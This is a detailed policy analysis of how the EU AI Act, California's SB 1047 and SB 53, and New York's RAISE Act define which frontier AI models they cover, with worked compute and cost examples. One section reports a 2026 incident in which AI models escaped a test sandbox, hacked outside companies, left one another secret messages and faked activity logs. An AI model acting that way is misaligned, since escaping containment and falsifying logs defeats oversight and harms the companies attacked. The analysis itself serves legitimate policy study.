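Suppose a company trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, which takes 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It uses another 0.4 × 10^24 to generate a trillion of those tokens with a larger model of its own, and 0.3 × 10^24 for later training. The compute used to train the larger model does not count, so the total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold.

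The model's size and compute weigh against designation. Its training dataset is larger than the one Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, and the text from the larger model may have improved the dataset's quality, but the Commission would need to find out by how much. The model takes in text and images and produces text, which is ordinary.

A model's test results could justify designating it even if it falls below the threshold. Suppose a model scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, 70% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval. The formula gives it a score of 3.1, well above GPT-4o's 0.99. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the Act's standard is the most advanced models. If the Commission chose a newer reference model with a score of 4.0, this model would fall short. The Commission might then consider whether the model can work alone for hours on software tasks, which the four benchmarks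 do not measure.

The user numbers are also open to dispute. The company has 14,000 registered business customers in the EU who can all select the new model, but only 6,000 have tried it. On a literal reading, "made available" covers all 14,000, so the presumption of high market impact applies. The company would reply that reach should mean actual use. It also has two million registered end users, but the annex gives no benchmark for judging whether that is a lot.

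The Commission could reasonably decide either to designate the model or not to. If it did, it would be safest to rely mainly on the model's capabilities and cite its reach as support, because a designation based on reach alone would face the objection that systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities.

### Arguments for and against the power

The main argument for the power is that it lets the Commission designate efficient and distilled models, which a compute threshold will miss more often as training methods improve. The Commission can also use evidence that emerges after a model's release, when, according to Recital 111, its full range of capabilities may be better understood. The power also means that a developer cannot be sure of avoiding the strictest duties by keeping its training run just below 10^25 FLOP.

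The same uncertainty affects developers who are not trying to avoid the law. A small company can calculate its training compute in advance, but it cannot predict whether the Commission will find its model equivalent to the most advanced ones. The Commission has said that it does not expect such companies to follow the safety rules before a designation. This protects them from breaking the rules unknowingly, but it does not help them budget for duties that might begin to apply a year after release.

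Designation is also likely to be slow. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full enforcement powers a year later. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Delay is especially harmful for open-source releases, which nobody can recall.

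By early December 2026, no designation under Article 52(4) and no qualified alert was publicly known. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects in late November, though it had already contributed questions to the Commission's inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic. An alert could have remained confidential, because alerts are not on the regulation's list of what the Commission must publish about the panel's work.

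The risk of political pressure is hard to judge because there are no decisions to examine. The Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade agreements, so it could have reasons to spare a European company or to avoid a dispute over a foreign one. Designations based on reach might be especially contentious because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, some governments see bias as a political rather than a technical question. The panel's independence offers some protection, but the Commission makes the final decision, and Article 52 does not require it to explain why it has not designated a model.

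## California: from SB 1047's cost test to SB 53's revenue test

California's legislature has passed two frontier AI bills, both by state senator Scott Wiener and both with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) combined that threshold with a test of the model's training cost, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses a test of the developer's revenue instead.

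### How SB 1047 measured cost

SB 1047 would have imposed heavy duties on developers. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm, and required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

SB 1047 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing was worth more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The developer would have had to reasonably assess that value using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, regardless of what it actually paid. A company that owned its chips would therefore have used the same price as one that rented them. Salaries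 and data did not count.

Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If cloud companies charge $2 an hour, the run is worth $139 million and meets the cost test. At $1 an hour, the run is worth $69 million, and the developer could use up to 1.44 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

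As computing became cheaper, a model would have needed more of it to meet the cost test. The bill would also have raised the $100 million threshold in line with inflation from 2026. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, so the cost test might have been stricter than the compute test from the start.

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated SB 1047's compute threshold every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold. The agency could therefore have narrowed the bill's scope by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would not have brought in any model that cost less than $100 million to train.

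Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The compute figure was 30% of the main threshold, close to the one-third share that the European Commission later chose, but it did not vary with the size of the original model. Other altered copies could count as "derivatives", for which the original developer remained responsible. Read literally, the bill treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a new covered model nor a derivative.

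### Why Newsom objected to a scope built on size

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether the model was used to make critical decisions or handle sensitive data.

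The first objection, that the bill was under-inclusive, applies to any compute threshold. The second fits SB 1047 less well. Whether a model is used in a hospital or a call centre matters a great deal for errors and discrimination, but the bill was mainly about weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant.

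In his veto message, Newsom did not propose another way to measure risk, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold but very different duties. It mostly requires developers to publish information and report incidents, so covering the wrong model does less harm.

### The working group's four kinds of threshold

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out the group's conclusions that June. They divide thresholds into four kinds:

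| Kind | Example | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue or number of employees | Can spare small firms that lack the staff to comply | Misses small firms with powerful models, and may catch large firms that are only trying out AI |
| Cost | Training compute or money spent | Developers can estimate compute before training, by fairly well-established methods | Predicts risk poorly, and needs frequent updates as training becomes more efficient |
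| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Measures dangerous abilities directly, and outsiders may be able to repeat the test | Gives a result only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Measures how many people depend on the model | Gives a result only after release, and developers of open models may not know it |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect startups might use headcount or revenue, while one that wants to prevent misuse might use tests of dangerous abilities. It should then consider how early anyone can determine the figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Verification matters because companies may not comply if they alone decide whether a law covers them, which the report says happened with an earlier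 AI policy in New York.

The report advises against ordinary developer-level thresholds because a small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. It also advises against using training compute alone, and agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute works best as an initial filter. It recommends that legislatures provide a way to replace whatever measure they choose, as well as to update the threshold number, and cites the EU's Annex XIII criteria and scientific panel as examples of such flexibility.

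### SB 53's definitions

SB 53 sets its scope with four definitions, each of which depends on the one before (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A **foundation model** is an AI model trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. As in the EU, a chess program does not qualify.

A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because both kinds count, a developer cannot reduce its total by switching to integer arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies, so a model can become a frontier model after its release.

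A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use enough compute to exceed the threshold. The 20,000-chip run described earlier would need 145 days to reach 10^26 operations, but a company that planned such a run would be a frontier developer from the first day of training.

A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. All their revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI or from California, so a large company cannot avoid the stricter duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

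Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, which suggests that the law covers a modifier only if its own computing exceeds 10^26 operations. But the definition of a frontier model adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, so a company that slightly modifies another firm's frontier model cannot be certain that it is exempt. SB 53 also does not explain how to count compute for synthetic data or distillation, which the European Commission's guidelines cover in detail.

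### Which duties apply to whom

The revenue test determines how much a frontier developer has to do:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | | Publish a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year |
| Releasing a frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as its intended uses, languages and restrictions | Also summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
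| Use inside the company | | Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework either |
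| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties | | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, although *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) mistakenly describes this as a duty of large frontier developers. The Attorney General can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face the $1 million penalty. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them.

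The calendar-year rule can change a company's duties without any change to its models. Suppose a company had $420 million in revenue in 2026 and starts a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations in March 2027. This makes it a frontier developer, and when it releases the model in November, it only has to publish the basic facts. If its 2027 revenue is $700 million, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and needs a framework that covers the model it has already released.

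### How the scope changed in summer 2025

In early July 2025, SB 53 still defined a "large developer" by compute alone, according to the July analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener then agreed to add a $100 million revenue threshold, a figure Anthropic had used in its own proposal for transparency rules. The committee cited the working group's doubts about compute and the wish to spare startups. The first is an odd reason for a revenue test, because the working group had also advised against thresholds based on developer size.

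A second set of amendments followed on 5 September. The main changes were:

| | Early July | After the committee's July amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue | No test | Over $100 million | Over $500 million, for the stricter duties only |
| Models | All of a large developer's foundation models | All of a large developer's foundation models | Only models above 10^26 |
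| Who can change the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says these changes answered opponents' concerns. Most of the changes narrowed the bill. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million no longer had the stricter duties, and models below 10^26 operations were no longer covered, even if a large developer had built them. But the final law's two-tier structure also gave basic duties to some companies that would have had none under the July amendments, such as one with $50 million in revenue and a frontier model.

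The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups still objected that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and they cited the working group's remarks about DeepSeek. The principle is sound, since a poorly funded company's model can be as dangerous as a rich one's. But DeepSeek is a poor example because, as Singer and Phillips-Robins note, its latest models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the law would have missed them even without a revenue test.

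The working group's opposite worry, about large companies that are only experimenting with AI, mostly does not apply to SB 53. A retailer with billions in sales has no duties under the law unless it also starts training a frontier model.

### From the Attorney General's power to an annual recommendation

Under the July draft, the Attorney General would have had to update the definition of a large developer by 1 January 2027 and each year after. The new definition could have used capabilities or financial resources as well as compute. But if the Attorney General found that poorly resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the law could not have covered them until the legislature agreed.

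The final law gives the task to California's Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must advise the legislature whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must take five factors into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the purposes of the California law
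- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply to them
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- external verifiability, meaning whether someone other than the developer can check.

The last three factors closely follow the working group's practical considerations. Compute gives early notice, but outsiders can rarely check it without access to the developer's or cloud provider's records. A capability test is easier for outsiders to repeat, but its results come after training. Revenue does well on all three factors if the company publishes audited accounts, but it is a poor indicator of danger.

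The definitions the department recommends must also apply to models "at the frontier" and to well-resourced developers, so it is not the obvious body to propose covering the kind of small, specialised model that worried Newsom. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

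An advisory role protects developers from sudden changes and leaves a politically important choice to elected representatives, but it also makes updates slower. The Attorney General could have changed the scope by regulation, but now both houses have to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it, even if everyone agrees that the threshold is out of date.

### No rebuttal and no designation

SB 53 does not let a developer exempt a model above 10^26 operations by showing that it is harmless, or let the state add a dangerous model below that threshold. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate only federal rules, which developers may then follow instead of California's incident-reporting rules.

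The July draft of SB 53 came closer than the final law to a rebuttable presumption. It required a large developer's safety protocol to explain how, if at all, it excluded foundation models that posed no material catastrophic risk. Developers could therefore have exempted some of their own models if they publicly explained why. The final law replaced the developer's judgement with the 10^26-operation threshold.

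This gives developers certainty. A company planning a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations knows that its model will not be a frontier model, however well it performs, unless later training takes the total past the threshold. The company need not prepare evidence for a regulator or wait for a decision, and a rival cannot lobby an agency to designate its model. In the EU, the same company would have to notify the Commission and carry out the duties of a systemic-risk provider while the Commission considered any rebuttal.

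Developers cannot get a model exempted by showing that it is weak. If a company spends 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a mediocre model, it remains a frontier model for as long as the definition stands. The burden is modest for a smaller developer, which only has to publish basic facts and report incidents. A large developer needs a framework, but it sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and can report that the model falls below them. How dangerous the model is can therefore affect what the developer should do, but not whether the law applies.

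The public bears more of the risk. If tests showed that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could help people make biological weapons, the state could not use SB 53 to demand a safety framework for it. The statute encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving such models.

SB 53 also does not require a developer to notify the state when it crosses the threshold. Companies have to work out for themselves whether they meet the definitions and keep checking, as the National Law Review advises. The working group warned about this situation, in which regulated companies decide whether the rules cover them.

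### How many companies the law covered at first

Published estimates of how many companies SB 53 covered at enactment conflict, mainly because some apply only one of the law's two tests, compute and revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no existing model met the compute threshold, which it describes as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The two statements contradict each other, because a company that has neither trained nor started training a frontier model is not a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The estimate of five to eight appears to count AI companies with high revenue without applying the compute test.

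The claim about compute is also wrong. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used more than a third of the threshold amount of compute, and according to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 passed the threshold in February 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three such models, although it wrongly says that the Attorney General can still adjust the definition.

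*SB 53 FAQs*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to meet both tests. The guide was written when the revenue threshold was $100 million, so its conclusion may not hold at $500 million. OpenAI's revenue was well above $500 million. xAI probably also meets the higher threshold under the affiliates rule, because in March 2025 it merged with the social network X, whose sales were much larger.

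The best-supported figure for September 2025 is therefore at least two large frontier developers. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a sufficiently large training run, and it does not have to announce the run.

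## The 2026 security incident that California's law did not reach

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, OpenAI models that the company was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outsiders already counted OpenAI as one of the few large frontier developers, but state officials said SB 53 did not require it to report the incident.

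The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it on 21 July, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for a hearing on 10 August. Anthropic then checked its test logs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar incident.

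At the hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which threshold he meant. SB 53 has one for compute, one for revenue and several for the harm that makes an incident reportable.

### Five explanations

Snow was answering Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, who had asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. He referred back to her earlier remarks, but these covered two separate problems, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Her main complaint was that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed. She also objected that the law applied only to incidents that threatened enormous harm.

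Journalists explained the gap differently. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, pointed to the harm requirement and an exclusion for safety tests. The Office of Emergency Services later gave a statement to Pho (2026) for *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published by the local news site Mission Local.

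| Source | Explanation | Comparison with the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | OpenAI did not meet "the threshold" | Could refer to compute, revenue or harm |
| Bauer-Kahan | No company met the thresholds in 2025, and an incident must threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage | Outsiders counted at least two companies above the compute and revenue thresholds, and a single injury is enough if a developer loses control of a model |
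| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | Developers report incidents that cause death, injury or over $1 billion in damage | Omits deception by a model, which can be reportable without any injury |
| KQED | The law requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety test | The exclusion applies only to deception, and only in tests designed to elicit it |
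| Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable | Concerns the type of incident, not the size of the model |

The office's statement is the best evidence of the state's reasoning because the office receives the reports. It suggests that officials thought the law did not cover this kind of incident, but it does not rule out that the model also fell below the law's compute threshold.

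### Which parts of the definition failed

Revenue cannot have been the reason. OpenAI's was far above the threshold, and in any case smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too.

Compute is harder to rule out. The incident itself must involve a frontier model, so it is not enough that OpenAI has trained one at some point. OpenAI said that the models responsible included the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Neither Snow nor the committee's paper gives the amount of compute used to train either one. The models' abilities do not show whether they crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year had used less.

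If the models were above the threshold, the incident also had to be a "critical safety incident". The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds:

- **Compromised weights:** someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's parameters without authorisation, resulting in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
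- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody reported a death or injury, which rules out the categories for compromised weights and loss of control. The incident came closer to the definition of catastrophic harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by what the model does, and OpenAI's models did two of the things it lists, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the risk must also be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. Nobody reported damage on that scale.

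According to a California Legislature analysis, the 2025 amendments narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". This keeps minor events out of the reporting system, but it also excludes near misses, which can reveal dangerous new abilities before anyone is hurt. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the law's own findings, which say that reporting should help the government respond when models develop such abilities.

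Deception is the most arguable of the four. Mission Local reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive way to subvert monitoring. METR published its report in late August, so Snow did not have it when he testified.

The exclusion for safety tests that KQED described does not clearly apply here. OpenAI designed the test to measure how well its models could hack, and the statute excludes only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer. OpenAI could reply that a model told to find ways around security will naturally try to get around its tester's security too.

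The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that about 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company without any human ordering it. But the agents were looking for the answers to a test, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its public products, which could count against this argument. At the hearing, OpenAI's witness declined to say how the incident should be classified legally until the company finished its investigation. The Office of Emergency Services has not published an analysis of the deception clause.

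The incident therefore did not meet the three definitions that depend on harm, but it may have met the one for deception. It is unclear whether the models exceeded 10^26 operations.

### Covered models and reportable events

SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident only if the law covers both the model and the event, so changing the definition of a covered model would not fix a fault in the definition of a reportable incident, or the reverse.

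If California had lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations before July, the law would have covered many more models, but an intrusion that injured nobody would still have fallen outside the three definitions that require harm. If the state had instead kept the threshold at 10^26 and required developers to report any break-in by a frontier model, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could have carried out the same attack without its developer having to report it.

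Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of the models involved in the company's incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lower. She may have meant that the model was less capable than the newest ones, not that it fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Either way, a lower threshold might have brought the model under SB 53 without making the incident reportable, because Anthropic did not report any injuries.

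Even a mandatory report might have told officials little. The state's reporting form has to ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably be more useful than anything SB 53 produced.

However, voluntary disclosure lets the company set the limits. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

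### OpenAI's request and Wiener's criticism

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

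SB 53 already covers some unreleased models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model, and the reporting form asks about internal use. But a model partway through training may not yet have used 10^26 operations, so extending the law to training would close a gap.

The new definition of an incident would matter more. It does not depend on injury or a billion dollars in damage, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. It would still leave out some escapes, such as one KQED describes in which another unreleased OpenAI model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Containment failed in that case, but posting to a public site does not by itself compromise anyone's confidential information.

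The Next Web notes that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. The company's proposal also came in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to pass it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised OpenAI's past lobbying but welcomed the proposal, because many policymakers had not realised that a model could be dangerous before release.

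Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work was not finished. By September he was arguing that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had several ways to trigger its requirements.

Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have required a report of the event, because the bill did not make reporting depend on injury. Developers would have had to report a covered model that acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It is less certain that the bill would have covered OpenAI's models, because it had the same compute threshold as SB 53. If the models were too small for SB 53, they were also too small for SB 1047.

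SB 1047's rules on outside audits and shutting down models might also have helped prevent the incident. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement, according to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law only requires the Department of Technology's annual recommendations to address which models and developers it covers. The definition of a critical safety incident mattered most in July, and the department's first review could leave that gap unaddressed.

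### Newsom's order and the November proposals

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. An executive order cannot change SB 53's definitions, but this one convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and explore how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. It also told agencies to speed up two new laws, one on independent organisations that verify AI safety and one creating a register of AI auditors.

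Before the state published its proposals, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) set out the choices California faced in carrying out SB 53. It treats which companies the law should cover and how the state should handle information about incidents as separate questions. It concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

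The state's recommendations followed on 18 November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations would also expand incident reporting.

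The summary says that "all AI companies" would have to follow the minimum standards. Taken literally, that would include a small company with a simple customer-service chatbot, so legislators would need to decide whether the standards apply to all developers or only to frontier developers. The summary does not propose a new compute threshold.

One proposal would classify a company as a large frontier developer if it invests significantly in AI research and development, whatever its revenue, according to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. AVERI's supportive statement appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions to the recommendations. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another supporter, also lists fixing the scope of existing state laws among the proposals.

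A spending test would cover developers that spend heavily on AI but earn too little to meet a revenue threshold. Suppose a startup spends $2 billion on AI research, has $40 million in revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 it has only the basic duties, but with a spending test it could also have to publish a safety framework and face civil penalties. AVERI's statement does not specify whether the spending test would replace only the revenue test or also the requirement to have started training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

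A spending test would have made no difference in July, because OpenAI already had enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer. Of the November proposals, expanded incident reporting is the most relevant to what went wrong, provided the new definition includes intrusions that injure nobody and the law covers the models responsible. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the reporting proposals as close to what he would have recommended, but cautioned that much depends on the legislation's wording. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January 2027 to put "full incident reporting" into law, along with safety standards, independent verification and shutdown powers.

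## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois: replacing a cost test with a revenue test

New York adopted a cost test much like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, then replaced it with the revenue test from SB 53. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 (2025). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the act's entire text.

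Hochul signed the first version on the understanding that legislators would change it. Her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and a new oversight office, but not any change to which developers the law covers.

The original RAISE Act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after signing, around 19 March 2026. The amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027, so the cost test was in force for about a week at most.

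### Three texts of one statute

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the version Hochul signed in December. It differs from an earlier draft, also on the Senate's website, and from the final definitions in the Senate's *Definitions* (2026).

| | Earlier draft | Signed December 2025 | Signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Any AI model | Any AI model | Foundation models only |
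| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Compute cost of the model | Over $100 million for all training | Over $100 million for the final training run | No test |
| Distilled models | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with one frontier model above $5 million and over $100 million spent in total | Developers with one frontier model and over $100 million spent in total | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates |
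| Developers still training their first frontier model | Some duties before training | None | Covered once training starts |

Some summaries of the amendment compare it with an earlier draft instead of the bill that passed. For example, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment dropped an annual audit and a $5 million test for each model, but legislators had removed both before the bill passed.

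Narrowing the definition from any AI model to foundation models could exclude models built for biology. A model trained only on DNA or protein data could have met the December definition if its training was large and expensive enough, but it would probably fall outside the final one, which requires broad training data and general output. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because it might not cover specialised models, and New York's amendment excludes even very large ones.

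### How New York would have priced compute

Like SB 1047, the December text based cost on market prices, not on what a developer paid. It priced the computing in the "final training run" at "the average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training began, so later price changes could not affect whether a model was covered.

The definition was still hard to apply. Cloud companies publish many prices for the same chip, depending on how long the customer commits to renting it, and the text did not specify which to average. The chip used in earlier examples performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations needs about 83 million chip-hours. The law would have covered the model at an average price of $1.30 an hour, which values the run at $108 million, but not at $1.10, which values it at $92 million. A developer that designs its own chips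 and does not rent them out would have had no published price to use.

The text also left "final training run" undefined. The phrase presumably excluded failed runs and experiments, but it was unclear whether it included the long period of reinforcement learning that now often follows pre-training. If pre-training cost $80 million and reinforcement learning $30 million, the model's compute cost was $80 million or $110 million, depending on whether the two stages counted as one run.

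Checking the answer would have been even harder. Nothing in the text required developers to file their calculation, so the Attorney General would have needed the developer's records of chips and hours, and evidence of market prices on the right date. The price was to be "reasonably assessed by the person doing the training", so a developer could have defended any reasonable estimate, even if another was more accurate.

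The $100 million figure had no adjustment for inflation, unlike SB 1047's, and no agency could change it. If cloud prices had fallen to 50 cents an hour for the same chip, a model would have needed almost 2.9 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

### The distillation clause

The December text had a second definition of a frontier model, which covered models that a developer had distilled from a larger frontier model at a compute cost of over $5 million. The larger model had to meet the main definition, which required over 10^26 operations and a compute cost of over $100 million, so a model distilled from another distilled model did not count.

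The text defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Applying this definition would have required comparing the two models' abilities, which added a capability test to a law that otherwise relied on numbers. It was also unclear whether a smaller model that matched the larger one only at programming would qualify.

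The distillation clause mainly affected companies that already had a large model of their own. They would also have needed a safety protocol for the smaller models they distilled from it. The duties fell only on "large developers", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. Any company that trained a model under the main definition had already spent that much on a single run, so the total could exempt only companies that distilled. A company that had spent only $11 million, distilling a rival's model, would have made a frontier model but had no duties.

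The final law has no distillation clause. A distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, and the law, like California's, does not specify whether any of the computing used by the larger model counts.

### Three developers under the old and new tests

The examples below use the same chip at $2 an hour, except where the table gives another price.

| Developer | December 2025 text | March 2026 text |
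|---|---|---|
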